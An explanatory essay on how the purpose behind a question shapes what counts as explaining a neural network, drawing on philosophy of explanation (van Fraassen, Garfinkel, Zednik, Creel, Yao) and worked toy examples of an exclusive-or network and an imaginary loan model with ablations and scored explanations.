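# How the purpose of an explanation changes what counts as explaining a neural network

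## What is known and unknown about a trained network

A neural network is a computer program that uses a long series of simple calculations to turn an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, into an output, such as a label or a risk score. Programmers write the general form of those calculations, but a training procedure sets the numbers in them by working through examples. The people who build large networks usually cannot say why an input led to a particular output. Research into such questions is called interpretability or explainable AI.

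Whether an answer counts as an explanation depends partly on who is asking and why. A bank clerk, a refused applicant, a regulator and a software engineer can all ask for an explanation of the same loan model, and the facts that satisfy one of them may be useless to another. A person's explanatory interest is the purpose for which they want an explanation, and it determines which questions a good answer has to settle. All four are asking about the same model, though, and its developers already know a good deal about it.

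### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, a small calculation that loosely resembles a brain cell. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and often replaces a negative sum with zero. The number it then passes on is its activation. A weight is the strength of one connection between neurons. Weights normally stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the activations of the layer before. In an image network, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

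A standard textbook network is small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and two neurons in the middle:

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

Six weights and three biases, two of them zero, define the whole thing. The table gives every case it can meet. (The last column belongs to an experiment described further on.)

| a | b | h1 | h2 | Output | Output with h2 set to zero |
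|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, a rule that logicians call "exclusive or".

A person could have picked the nine numbers here, but in practice training finds them. It typically starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the right answers for a batch of examples, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with the next batch. A large language model has billions of weights set this way. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) both explain that developers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges from it.

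Developers have every weight and can print every activation for any input, but that is not enough to understand the network. Even in the small network, the nine numbers carry no labels, and a reader recognises "exclusive or" in them only by running all four cases and knowing the rule beforehand. Nobody can run all the cases of a language model, and much of what it does may match no rule that anyone has named. The numbers also interact. In the small network, h2 makes no difference until both inputs are 1, and in a large network the effect of one weight can depend on thousands of others. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) adds that many networks represent abstract properties of their training data that do not line up with individual weights, so knowing those representations would explain more than knowing the weights does. The physicist Steven Weinberg, quoted in *The philosophical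 novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008), made a similar point about water. Someone with a computer record of every molecule's motion in a glass would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it.

Researchers disagree about how much remains unknown. Anthropic's interpretability research page, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, opens by saying that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more hopeful. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of the units he examined have one main job and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. A project he started in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. He offers his view as a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. Shone and Dunlap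 (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, lend it some support. In open models, they found that selected neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search does, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But a list of what each neuron responds to does not explain why one input led to one output, which requires working out how thousands of those neurons combined. Anthropic's team pursued that larger aim for years, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it has now moved most of its effort to work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

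### Interventions and ablations

Besides reading the numbers in a network, researchers can intervene, which means setting a variable to a chosen value and observing what follows. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution, often by setting it to zero. The last column of the table shows an ablation of h2. Without h2, the network counts how many inputs are 1. This changes the output only when both inputs are 1, the case in which h2 normally cancels the count.

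OpenAI did the same on a larger scale. Its researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing the vast majority of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. One task was to close a quotation with the same mark, single or double, that had opened it. In one model, they traced this behaviour to a handful of parts: two neurons in the first layer, a later step that copies the type of the opening mark forward, and a few channels that carry information between them. The model failed the task when they deleted those few connections, so the connections were necessary. They were also sufficient, because the model still closed the quotation correctly when everything else was removed. This is about as complete as accounts of a language model's behaviour get, but it covers one very simple behaviour in a model far smaller than the leading ones.

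### Opaque to whom, and about what

*From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) treats an explanation, to a first approximation, as an answer to a why-question. It uses the standard philosophical terms "explanandum" for what someone wants explained and "explanans" for what explains it. If someone asks why a window shattered, the shattering is the explanandum and the thrown rock is the explanans. With a neural network, the explanandum may be one output, a pattern across many outputs, a capability, or the fact that training ended with these weights rather than others.

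Whether a network is opaque also depends on who is trying to understand it. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, defined opacity in this way for computer simulations, and others have since applied his definition to machine learning. Humphreys proposes that a process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t exactly when X does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at t. It is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes that knowledge impossible, as when a human tries to know every step of a large simulation. On this definition, a network is opaque only relative to an agent and a time. A loan model can be opaque to a regulator and stop being so after the regulator reads an engineer's report, even though the model's weights have not changed.

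The definition then depends almost entirely on the word "relevant", which Humphreys says little about. He remarks in a footnote that what counts as relevant will depend on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader considers a step part of the justification and another finds it too trivial to state. Zednik takes an element to be something like a step in the transformation of input into output, and calls it epistemically relevant if the agent knows it and can cite it to explain another element or the final output. This cannot be right as written, because if relevant elements are by definition ones the agent already knows, nothing is ever opaque to anybody. We can fix the definition by counting an element as relevant if the person could cite it once they knew it. For a bank teller, a relevant element might be the format in which the program expects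 a date of birth, while for most people a weight will not be relevant. Zednik's larger argument about stakeholders and their questions starts from this point. A system is opaque to a person, in these terms, when they lack the facts about it that would answer their question.

People can be missing different facts about the same network. Philosophers call a network inference-opaque when experts cannot tell, by inspecting it, why in general it gives the outputs it does for its inputs. They call it training-opaque when experts cannot tell how its training data produced its weights. Similarly, one doctor might defend a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the scan, and another by pointing to earlier patients with identical symptoms.

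Either kind of opacity can occur alone. Anyone can follow the exclusive-or network from input to output, but if it had been trained on thousands of examples in random order, nobody could tell from its weight of −2 which examples produced that value. The reverse is true of a very large naive Bayes classifier that stores how often each word appears in favourable and in unfavourable reviews. Any one of its numbers is easy to recompute from the data, but with a million of them nobody can keep in mind why a long review was classified as favourable. Size alone therefore seems to be enough for inference-opacity, while training-opacity comes from adjusting weights in small steps whose order affects the result. A method that reduces a network to something readable may be no help to a person who wants to know which training examples are responsible.

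Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each at a different level of the computing system. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors in them only by comparing the results, although their whole field relied on these packages. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. Reading the code would not reveal that cosmic rays had flipped bits in a balloon-borne telescope's computer, or that a score for the risk of reoffending rests on racially skewed arrest records.

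Creel holds that a person can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the others. She disagrees with Humphreys, who had earlier expected that breaking a process into acceptable steps would also lead to an understanding of the whole. Neural networks support her view. Someone who has the weights and the input can trace every neuron's response to a new image and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. That person lacks functional transparency for the algorithm the network has learned, but the developers do understand the training algorithm, since they wrote it.

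### Explaining, justifying and learning about the world

Whether a bank may rely on a risk score is a different question from why the score came out as it did. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán treats the first as a question of justification. He observes that current approaches mostly try to answer it by revealing an algorithm's functions and variables and showing how they produce the output. He defends an alternative, computational reliabilism, which holds that the reliability of the process can justify accepting an output without appeal to the algorithm's inner workings. People already treat many instruments this way, including thermometers, which most users trust without being able to say how they work.

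A network's record of success supports trust only in cases that resemble those it was tested on, and sometimes it takes an explanation to find out which resemblances matter. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The friendly tanks had all been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one, and the network was sorting the pictures by the weather. Its score on those pictures looked like a good reason to trust it, but an explanation of its behaviour would have shown that it was not.

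Räz separates understanding of a model, which means explaining its behaviour or training, from understanding with a model, which means using it to help explain the data or the world. Scientists often want the second kind. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider who were considering deep learning to sort particle collisions. The existing procedure keeps about 100 of the 600 million collisions that occur each second. Physicists could learn why the program kept a certain collision without learning what happened to the particles in it, and those whom Creel quotes doubted that such a classifier would give them much insight into new physics. Similarly, a complete account of the loan model's arithmetic might show a bank's economist only that a certain history correlates with failure to repay, without explaining why people with that history fail to repay.

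### Four purposes and one loan model

Even people who want the network's own behaviour explained have different purposes. A predictive explanation lets someone foresee what the network will do on new inputs, such as which of next month's self-employed applicants a bank's model will refuse. A causal explanation identifies which changes to inputs, internals or training would change the behaviour, for example whether the model would have approved a refused applicant if she had earned 300 euros more a month. A mechanistic explanation describes the network's parts, what each does and how together they produce the behaviour, such as the steps through which a home address raises the risk score. An engineering explanation shows how to change, repair or check the network and what else the change will affect, for example how the bank can stop the model from penalising a foreign place of birth and which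 other decisions will shift as a result.

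## The argument that opacity depends on the question

Humphreys's definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. A stronger claim is that one person, at one moment, can find the same network transparent for one question and opaque for another. The argument for it has five premises:

1. To explain something is to answer a question about it.
2. A question fixes a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives the asker has in mind, and a relevance relation, which is the kind of fact that counts as an answer.
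3. People with different purposes ask different questions about the same network.
4. Knowledge that answers one question may not answer another.
5. A network is opaque to someone who lacks the facts that would answer their question.

It follows that whether a network is opaque depends on the question. The last premise defines opacity in terms of questions, but this would hardly matter if everybody asked the same question, or if one body of knowledge answered all their questions. The argument therefore depends mostly on premises 3 and 4.

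### Contrast and relevance

The bank robber Willie Sutton supposedly told an interviewer that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. Snopes reports that he never said it, but the philosopher Alan Garfinkel uses the story in *Forms of Explanation* (1981). In his version, a priest asks Sutton the question in prison. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton answers as if the priest had asked why he robs banks rather than, say, grocery shops. His answer is true but useless to the priest, because banks are also where the money is for people who don't steal.

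Garfinkel concludes that an explanation is always relative to a set of alternatives, a view he calls explanatory relativity. In another of his examples, a teacher decides before an exam that exactly one student will get an A, and Mary gets it. The quality of her paper explains why she got the A rather than somebody else, but not why one student got an A rather than none or ten, because the teacher had already decided that. The same distinction applies to a bank that can afford only a hundred loans a month. An applicant's low income may explain why the model ranked her below her neighbour, while the bank's budget explains why the cut-off fell between them.

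Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, developed the same idea into a theory of why-questions. He asks what someone might mean by "Why did Adam eat the apple?" "Because he was hungry" is a good answer if the alternative was to hand the apple back to Eve, and a bad one if the alternative was some other fruit in the garden. On his account a why-question has three parts, which we can write as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

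- P is the topic, the statement that the asker wants explained.
- X is the contrast class, made up of P and its rivals.
- R is the relevance relation.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Whoever gives it is committed to the claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A bears the relation R to P and X. If P is false, the question does not arise, so someone who asks why the model refused an applicant it had approved needs to be told that the model approved the applicant.

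The relevance relation matters even when the contrast is clear. Suppose a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. This would normally be a cheeky answer, because the father wants to hear about a purpose, such as expected visitors. If they were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, it would be the answer he needed. Van Fraassen thinks a change of relevance relation can even reverse an explanation. The height of a tower ordinarily explains the length of its shadow. But in one of his stories, a housemaid reports that the owner built his tower high enough for its shadow to cover a certain terrace at sunset, and then the shadow explains the height. Kitcher and Salmon object that the theory lets anything count as an explanation unless van Fraassen adds objective limits, which he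 would rather avoid. He does set one limit, which is that accepted science supplies the list of relevant factors and the context only selects from it.

Changing the contrast in a question can also leave someone unable to answer it, even though they know as much as before. Van Fraassen's example is a mayor with paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. If his mother asks why he has it and his brothers do not, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If all the members of his country club have had untreated syphilis and someone asks why only he has paresis, there is no answer. Similarly, suppose a clerk knows only that a loan model penalises short employment. She can explain why it refused a newly hired applicant rather than his long-serving colleague, but not why it refused just one applicant from a batch who were all newly hired.

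It is harder to define what makes an answer favour P over its rivals. Van Fraassen discusses a proposal by Bengt Hannson, on which A is a good answer exactly when

Pr(P | A) > the average of Pr(Xᵢ | A) over the members Xᵢ of the contrast class.

Given A, the topic has to be more probable than the average alternative. This test is too lenient. Nearly everyone who takes vitamin C recovers from a cold, so "because he took vitamin C" passes even if vitamin C has no effect on colds. Similarly, an entry on a loan form could pass because it is correlated with refusals, even if it did nothing to cause them.

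Van Fraassen's theory covers only why-questions, but people also ask what a network does and how it does it. Some of these questions have a contrast class too. Zednik describes an experiment in which Hupkes and colleagues asked which of two strategies a network uses to work out sums with brackets, such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7). A recursive strategy evaluates each bracket when it closes, and should be storing −1 after the 3. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total and flips signs where necessary, and should be storing 6 at that point. The researchers trained a second network to read the stored value off the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the cumulative strategy better. Other how-questions may have no contrast class, as when an engineer asks how a model recognises sarcasm without any rival algorithms in mind. The relevance relation still restricts the answer to steps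 in a computation, which is enough for the argument, but the part of premise 2 about contrast classes can be relied on only for why-questions.

### Explanations as facts in the world

Some philosophers reject the first premise. On the ontic view, an explanation consists of the causes or mechanism that produced something, not what one person tells another about it, so rust explains a bridge's collapse whether or not anyone asks why it fell. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, names Wesley Salmon as a defender of this view. Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, defends a version of it for mechanisms.

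In Salmon's later work, such an explanation exhibits the causal processes and interactions that led up to an event. He separates real causal processes from apparent ones by whether they carry a mark. If a car scrapes a wall, the scrape stays on the car as it drives on. The car's shadow also changes shape when it crosses the wall, but it recovers as soon as it has passed. By this standard, a network's run from input to output is a real causal process, since a change to an early activation can carry through to the result. The complete explanation of a refusal would then exist inside the computer before anyone asked for it. Opacity would depend only on how much of that explanation a person had failed to see, whatever question they were asking.

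Van Fraassen replies that people never use "explanation" to mean the whole causal history. Small differences in the Irish elk's speed, hooves or food supply might have saved it from extinction, but biologists explain the extinction by its huge antlers. He also imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests. No why-question would arise for this being, so it would have all the information anyone could need but no explanations. Information explains only in relation to a question, just as a person is older only in relation to someone else. A defender of the ontic view need not accept this argument, because it assumes that an explanation is an answer, which is the point in dispute.

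A better reply is to weaken premise 1 to say that a person's question determines which explanatory facts they need. Someone who thinks that explanations exist in the world can accept this, and the remaining premises work as before. Craver himself relies on contrasts. Khalifa, in *Contrastive explanations as social accounts*, lists Craver's 2007 book among the contrastive accounts of explanation. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, draws on Craver for the principle that the relevant causes are those that make a difference to the contrast someone asks about. On this account, a mechanism is always the mechanism of a particular phenomenon. "Refused rather than approved" and "refused rather than passed to a human" are different phenomena, and different parts of a loan model may be responsible for them.

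The ontic view is right that an explanation must be true. An account that satisfies a customer but cites steps the network never took does not explain what the network did. Van Fraassen's theory also requires the reason, A, to be true. Yao treats accuracy and understanding as separate tests, and an account can pass either one and fail the other.

### From six roles to four questions

To argue that people with different purposes ask different questions, Zednik starts from a list of six roles that people can have in relation to a machine learning system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) drew up the list in *Interpretable to Whom?* after discussing many scenarios, including web advertising, bail decisions and loans. Creators build the system, operators enter inputs and receive outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people whom the decisions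 affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it.

Zednik then asks what each of them has to know to do their part, and sorts this knowledge using a scheme that the neuroscientist David Marr set out in *Vision* (1982) for explaining how brains and other systems process information. Marr distinguished three levels, and one of his examples was a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the register does and why that is appropriate. It adds, and addition suits the job because, for instance, a customer's bill should not depend on the order in which the goods reach the till. The algorithmic level covers how it adds, perhaps by starting with the right-hand digits and carrying. The implementational level covers where this happens physically, such as in metal wheels or electronic circuits.

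A loan model illustrates the four questions. Explaining what the model does means giving the function f that maps each combination of entries, such as income and date of birth, to a risk score. Explaining why it does this, in Zednik's sense, means identifying a regularity f′ in the world, such as a correlation between people's actual incomes and their repayment of loans, and showing that f tracks it. Explaining how it does this means giving the intermediate states s₁, s₂, … sₙ through which the model gets from the entries to the score. Explaining where it does this means naming the hardware that carries out those steps. The table shows which question Zednik mainly assigns to each role.

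| Role | Who this is at the bank | A fact they may lack | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Teller | The date format the program expects | What |
| Executor | Back-office employee | That a score of 0.794 means high risk | Why |
| Decision-subject | Loan applicant | Which factors counted against them | Why |
| Data-subject | Earlier applicant | Which of their data the system holds | Why |
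| Examiner | Regulator or lawyer | Whether the model links foreign birth with risk | Why |
| Creator | Software engineer | Which internal variables lead to the score | How, sometimes where |

Zednik therefore thinks that people in four of the six roles, who mainly ask why, should be "looking out" at the world in which the system learned and operates, although the usual talk is of opening the black box. Only creators regularly need to look inside. He imagines a model that combines many entries into something like the category "foolhardy" and so rates a past victim of a Ponzi scheme as a risk. A bank employee might notice nothing unusual about this customer. An engineer who wanted to change how the model treats her would need to find the category and learn what it does. The "where" question can matter after a fatal crash, when investigators may have to recover data from the hardware of a self-driving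 car that no longer runs.

To support premise 4, Zednik considers which questions each existing technique can answer. An input heatmap marks the parts of an input that contributed most to an output. A teller can use one to see that a strange score is more likely to come from a wrongly formatted date of birth than from a misspelled surname. An engineer can use one to decide what should change in the model's behaviour, but will normally need another technique to find out how to change it. *Explanation for Whom?* describes a related case, in which a developer and a regulator both read the same plot of input contributions carefully and disagree about whether it has explained anything. These examples are only illustrations, since Zednik did not test what tellers or applicants can do with a heatmap. They make the premise plausible, and it claims only that an answer to one question may not answer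 another.

People can also mean different things by "why". Tomsett and colleagues suggest that a loan applicant may want to know how to change her behavior to get a lower risk score. In van Fraassen's terms, she is asking why the model refused rather than approved her, and only changes within her power are relevant. An answer of Zednik's kind would be that people with low incomes default more often and that the model has learned this pattern. That may be true, but it doesn't tell her how much more she would have to earn, which depends only on f. On Zednik's scheme, her question is a detailed one about what the model does. He has therefore assigned decision-subjects the wrong question, or at least only one of the questions they ask. The mistake supports his larger argument, though, because it shows that two questions in the same words can need different facts to answer.

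### Roles as a guide to questions

Zednik's text does not fully match the table. He says that examiners ask why when he introduces the roles, but in his conclusion he groups them with creators as people who ask how. He also allows that applicants may ask where, because the country that stores their data determines which privacy law applies. He sets aside differences in background and training between people in the same role.

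The roles are less distinct than they look in a table. Someone who uses a route-planning app is its operator, executor and decision-subject all at once. Tomsett and colleagues report that they disagreed among themselves about who the executor is when a doctor uses a diagnostic system, since the doctor recommends a treatment but the patient makes the final choice. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), another paper by members of the same team, separates developers, who want to test and debug an application, from theorists, who want to understand neural networks in general, though both count as creators. People concerned with fairness and accountability appear in all six roles.

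In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), Hong, Hullman and Bertini found that industry practitioners' tasks and strategies also depended on whether they were conceiving, building or deploying a model. So a person's questions can change while their job stays the same. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based schemes for confusing what people need with how expert they are. Under such schemes, creators need detail about individual cases because they know most about machine learning, but an auditor with much less expertise might want the same detail.

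All this counts against using a person's job title to decide what to tell them, but not against premise 3, which concerns purposes. If two creators ask different questions because one is fixing a product and the other is developing a theory, that further supports the premise.

Yao's classification avoids the difficulty by starting from what someone wants to change. It has two axes. One runs from particular outputs to general patterns, and the other from the mechanism of the model to its social setting, which Yao adds as a fourth level above Marr's three. This gives four types:

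- A Diagnostic-explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output, such as the entries that raised one applicant's score.
- An Expectation-explanation gives general regularities, so that people know what sort of output to expect.
- An Explication-explanation makes an output understandable to the person who receives it.
- A Role-explanation justifies using the model for a certain job, given the rules and people around it.

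Yao compares the first type with the flight recorder of a crashed aircraft. The recorder preserves the plane's state just before the accident, but investigators must also examine pilots, maintenance crews and regulations, and recommend how to prevent the next crash. Similarly, if a patient receives the wrong prescription, establishing that a qualified doctor wrote it is not enough, because the doctor's instruments may have been faulty.

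However, the four types do not answer the same sort of question. A Role-explanation is close to what Durán calls justification. An Explication-explanation differs from a Diagnostic one mainly in how well it suits its audience, and Yao accepts that it should rest on an accurate diagnosis. Yao adds to Zednik the social setting and a better principle of sorting. Someone who wants one decision reversed needs different facts from someone who wants to set the rules for a whole industry, whatever their jobs are.

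Yao and Zednik also apply Marr's levels differently. Yao takes the algorithmic level of a neural network to be its architecture, the general design that its developers chose, while Zednik takes it to be the series of steps that the trained network goes through. A developer could therefore fully answer "How does it work?" in Yao's sense without being able to answer it at all in Zednik's.

### Whether a complete account would answer everything

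The most direct objection to premise 4 is that all these questions are about one machine. Anyone with a complete account of its mechanism would seem able to answer them all. If so, we ask different questions only because our knowledge is incomplete.

Some questions cannot be answered from the network alone, even in principle. The finished weights do not record which training examples produced them. They also do not show whether people born abroad repay their loans as reliably as others, which an examiner needs to know to judge whether the model has learned a real pattern or a prejudice. Answering Zednik's why-questions always requires knowledge of the world outside the network as well as of the network itself.

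The weights do determine the answers to questions about the network's own behaviour. Suppose a regulator has all the weights of a loan model with 60 yes-or-no inputs and asks whether foreign birth alone could ever turn an approval into a refusal. The weights determine the answer, but ruling the possibility out by trying all 2⁶⁰ combinations of inputs would take more than 36,000 years at a million a second. Other methods may be much faster, but she does not know the answer until somebody has done the work. For such questions, premise 4 is true only as a claim about what people can derive and use, and the objection is right about what follows from the weights in principle.

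Premise 5 needs the same reading. If having the weights counted as having every fact that follows from them, no network would be opaque to its developers, and their complaints would make no sense. Zednik points out that what a person cannot know, in Humphreys's sense, depends on practical limits of time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make a network less opaque without any new measurements. A network may also be more opaque to one regulator than to another with the same question and the same files, if only one of them has the resources to search for the answer.

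More detail can also make it harder to find the answer. Garfinkel considers a rabbit that a fox has eaten. Their exact paths explain why this fox caught the rabbit where and when it did. But if there were so many foxes that another would soon have caught it, those paths do not explain why the rabbit died rather than survived. Likewise, a record of every activation explains why an applicant's score was exactly 0.794. But if nearly anyone with her income would have scored above the bank's limit, her income explains the refusal, and most of the record is irrelevant. Yao makes a similar point about ordinary software, which nobody explains by describing how electrons move in the processor.

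Van Fraassen doubts that a complete account could simply include the answers to all the questions side by side. He takes an example from Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a death on the road to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen argues that these answers do not combine, because the planner takes the bad brakes as given and asks what lower shrubs would have changed, while the carriage-builder does the reverse. This slightly overstates the problem, since better brakes and lower shrubs could each have prevented the death, and one report could say so. But a reader could not tell from the report which of them to act on unless it was clear what the reader was responsible for.

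A correct and relevant answer may still use terms that the person asking cannot follow. Páez observes that a doctor or parole officer who uses an opaque model is not expected to acquire a computer scientist's expertise. Zednik suggests that society may sometimes have to rely on experts instead, such as a witness who testifies in court about how a model works. An applicant could win her case through such testimony without being able to say why the model refused her.

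## One small loan model, four kinds of question

A way of scoring explanations makes it easier to check whether the same explanation can be good for one question and bad for another. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Their title refers to a brain-scan study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and they warn that interpretability methods can likewise find explanations in networks with random weights. They want researchers to state what an explanation is for before judging whether it succeeds.

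### Scoring an explanation

On their account, anyone who sets out to explain a network makes three choices, which together define an interpretability task:

- μ is a distribution over questions about the network. It fixes which questions matter and how much weight each one gets.
- E is the class of admissible explanations, such as short rules, or circuits made of the network's own parts.
- D is an error measure, which gives the distance between two answers to the same question.

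They treat every explanation e in E as a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network when someone asks a question about it. The risk of an explanation is its average error:

L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(N(q), e(q))

Here N(q) is the true answer, which we could find by running the network or intervening on it, and e(q) is the explanation's answer. If D is 0 when the two agree and 1 when they differ, the risk L(e) is the share of questions for which the explanation's answer is wrong, and 1 − L(e) is its fidelity. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest risk.

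We can then represent an explanatory interest as a choice of μ. Someone who wants to predict a network's decisions puts all the weight on questions about what it does with ordinary inputs, while someone who wants to control it puts weight on questions about interventions. A person's purpose can also affect the choice of E and D. Méloux and colleagues suggest restricting E to explanations that people can follow, because studies indicate that we can mentally simulate only a few interacting parts. A bank might also want a D that treats a wrongly predicted approval as worse than a wrongly predicted refusal. But the loan model below needs only one simple D, and most of the differences come from μ.

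### The model and its hundred applicants

This loan model is imaginary, and so are its applicants. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1. x1 is 1 if the applicant has a high income, and x2 is 1 if she lives in a postcode that the bank favours. Between input and output are two neurons, or hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)

Engineers call the function max(0, ·) ReLU. h1 copies the postcode, and h2 is 1 only when the income is high and the postcode is favoured. The model approves the loan if h1 + h2 is at least 1.

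| High income (x1) | Favoured postcode (x2) | Applicants | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Approve |
| 0 | 0 | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Approve |

The model approves exactly the 50 people who live in favoured postcodes. Nearly all of them also have high incomes, so the link to postcode is hard to notice from the decisions alone.

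### Predicting a decision and changing it

Suppose a clerk summarizes the model with the rule "approve if income is high". The rule matches 95 of the 100 decisions. It fails for the three high-income applicants whom the model refuses and the two low-income applicants whom it approves. If μ consists of the 100 questions "What does the model decide about this applicant?", the rule's risk is 0.05. A clerk who had seen the decisions on ten applicants picked at random would have a 58% chance of seeing no exceptions.

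The clerk's rule is a very small example of a common kind of surrogate. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, compares rule lists and small decision trees to scientists' toy models, because these surrogates let non-experts understand an opaque model through the inputs that matter most to its output. The clerk's rule, however, relies on an input that doesn't affect the loan model's output.

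Flipping an applicant's income alone changes none of the 100 decisions, and flipping her postcode alone changes all of them. Suppose μ now consists of 200 questions, two for each applicant: "Would the decision change if we flipped her income?" and "Would the decision change if we flipped her postcode?" According to the clerk's rule, the answer is always yes for income and always no for postcode. All 200 answers are wrong, so the same rule that had a risk of 0.05 now has a risk of 1.

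Even a small rewording of the questions changes the result. If we ask what the decision would be after the flip, rather than whether it would change, the rule is right in 10 of the 200 cases and its risk is 0.95. One of those 10 is a high-income applicant from an unfavoured postcode. The model refuses her and would still refuse her if her income were low. The rule also gives a refusal for the low income, but only because it wrongly gave an approval for her actual income.

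The rule "approve if the postcode is favoured" has a risk of 0 on all these questions, so a clerk who found it would not need the other rule. But the clerk's only evidence for preferring it comes from five applicants. Without them, both rules would have matched every decision, and no record of those decisions, however long, could have shown which input the model was using, though an intervention on a single applicant would have.

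The same difference arises when someone wants to know how much each input contributed to a decision. A popular method uses Shapley values, from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the average change it makes to the expected output. The result depends on how we fill in the inputs not yet revealed. An observational version draws them from people who share the revealed inputs, while an interventional version draws them without regard to the revealed inputs.

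Suppose a refused applicant has a low income and an unfavoured postcode. Half of all applicants get a loan and she does not, so the two inputs must share a difference of −0.5. In the interventional version, postcode receives all of it and income receives none. In the observational version, learning her income before her postcode reduces her expected chance of approval from 0.5 to 2/49, or about 0.04, because few low-income applicants live in favoured postcodes. Learning it after her postcode makes no difference. Averaging the two changes gives income −0.23, almost half of the total, even though the model's decisions ignore income. Postcode receives the remaining −0.27.

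Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is right in general, and they tested both for two purposes. In the first test, they trained a model to predict defaults using real data from the lending site LendingClub. They then changed up to ten of each hypothetical applicant's inputs to the average value, starting with those the Shapley values ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The second test used gene activity in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The observational ranking found more of the 40, since a model may ignore an important gene if another carries similar information. Both tests used simple linear models, and no real applicant acted on the advice. Still, the results give practical support to Räz's distinction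 between understanding a model and understanding the world with it.

### A backup that single tests miss

One mechanistic question about the loan model is what its two hidden units do, and researchers usually answer it by ablating each unit. Setting h1 to zero changes two decisions, those for the low-income applicants in favoured postcodes, and setting h2 to zero changes none. Setting both to zero changes 50 decisions, because the model then refuses everybody. For the 48 applicants with a high income and a favoured postcode, either unit is enough for approval, so removing just one doesn't change the decision. A researcher who ablated the units only one at a time might therefore wrongly conclude that h1 matters a little and h2 not at all.

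Real language models have backups too, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test for pieces of a model's weights: on any given input, researchers should be able to remove the unimportant pieces in any combination without changing the output. Applied to the hidden units, this test rules out the conclusion that neither matters to those 48 applicants. It does not settle which one does, because we could call either h1 or h2 important and the other unimportant, and still pass the test.

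The scoring scheme shows what is missing. Let E contain the four possible circuits: both units, h1 alone, h2 alone, and neither. To get an answer from a circuit, we set the units outside it to zero. On the 100 questions about ordinary decisions, the circuits have these risks:

- both units: 0
- h1 alone: 0
- h2 alone: 0.02
- neither unit: 0.50

Two circuits are perfect, and anyone who prefers the simpler one will choose h1 alone. But if we also ask what the model would decide with h1 set to zero, only the circuit with both units remains perfect. The h1-only circuit predicts that the model would refuse everybody, whereas the real model still approves 48 people.

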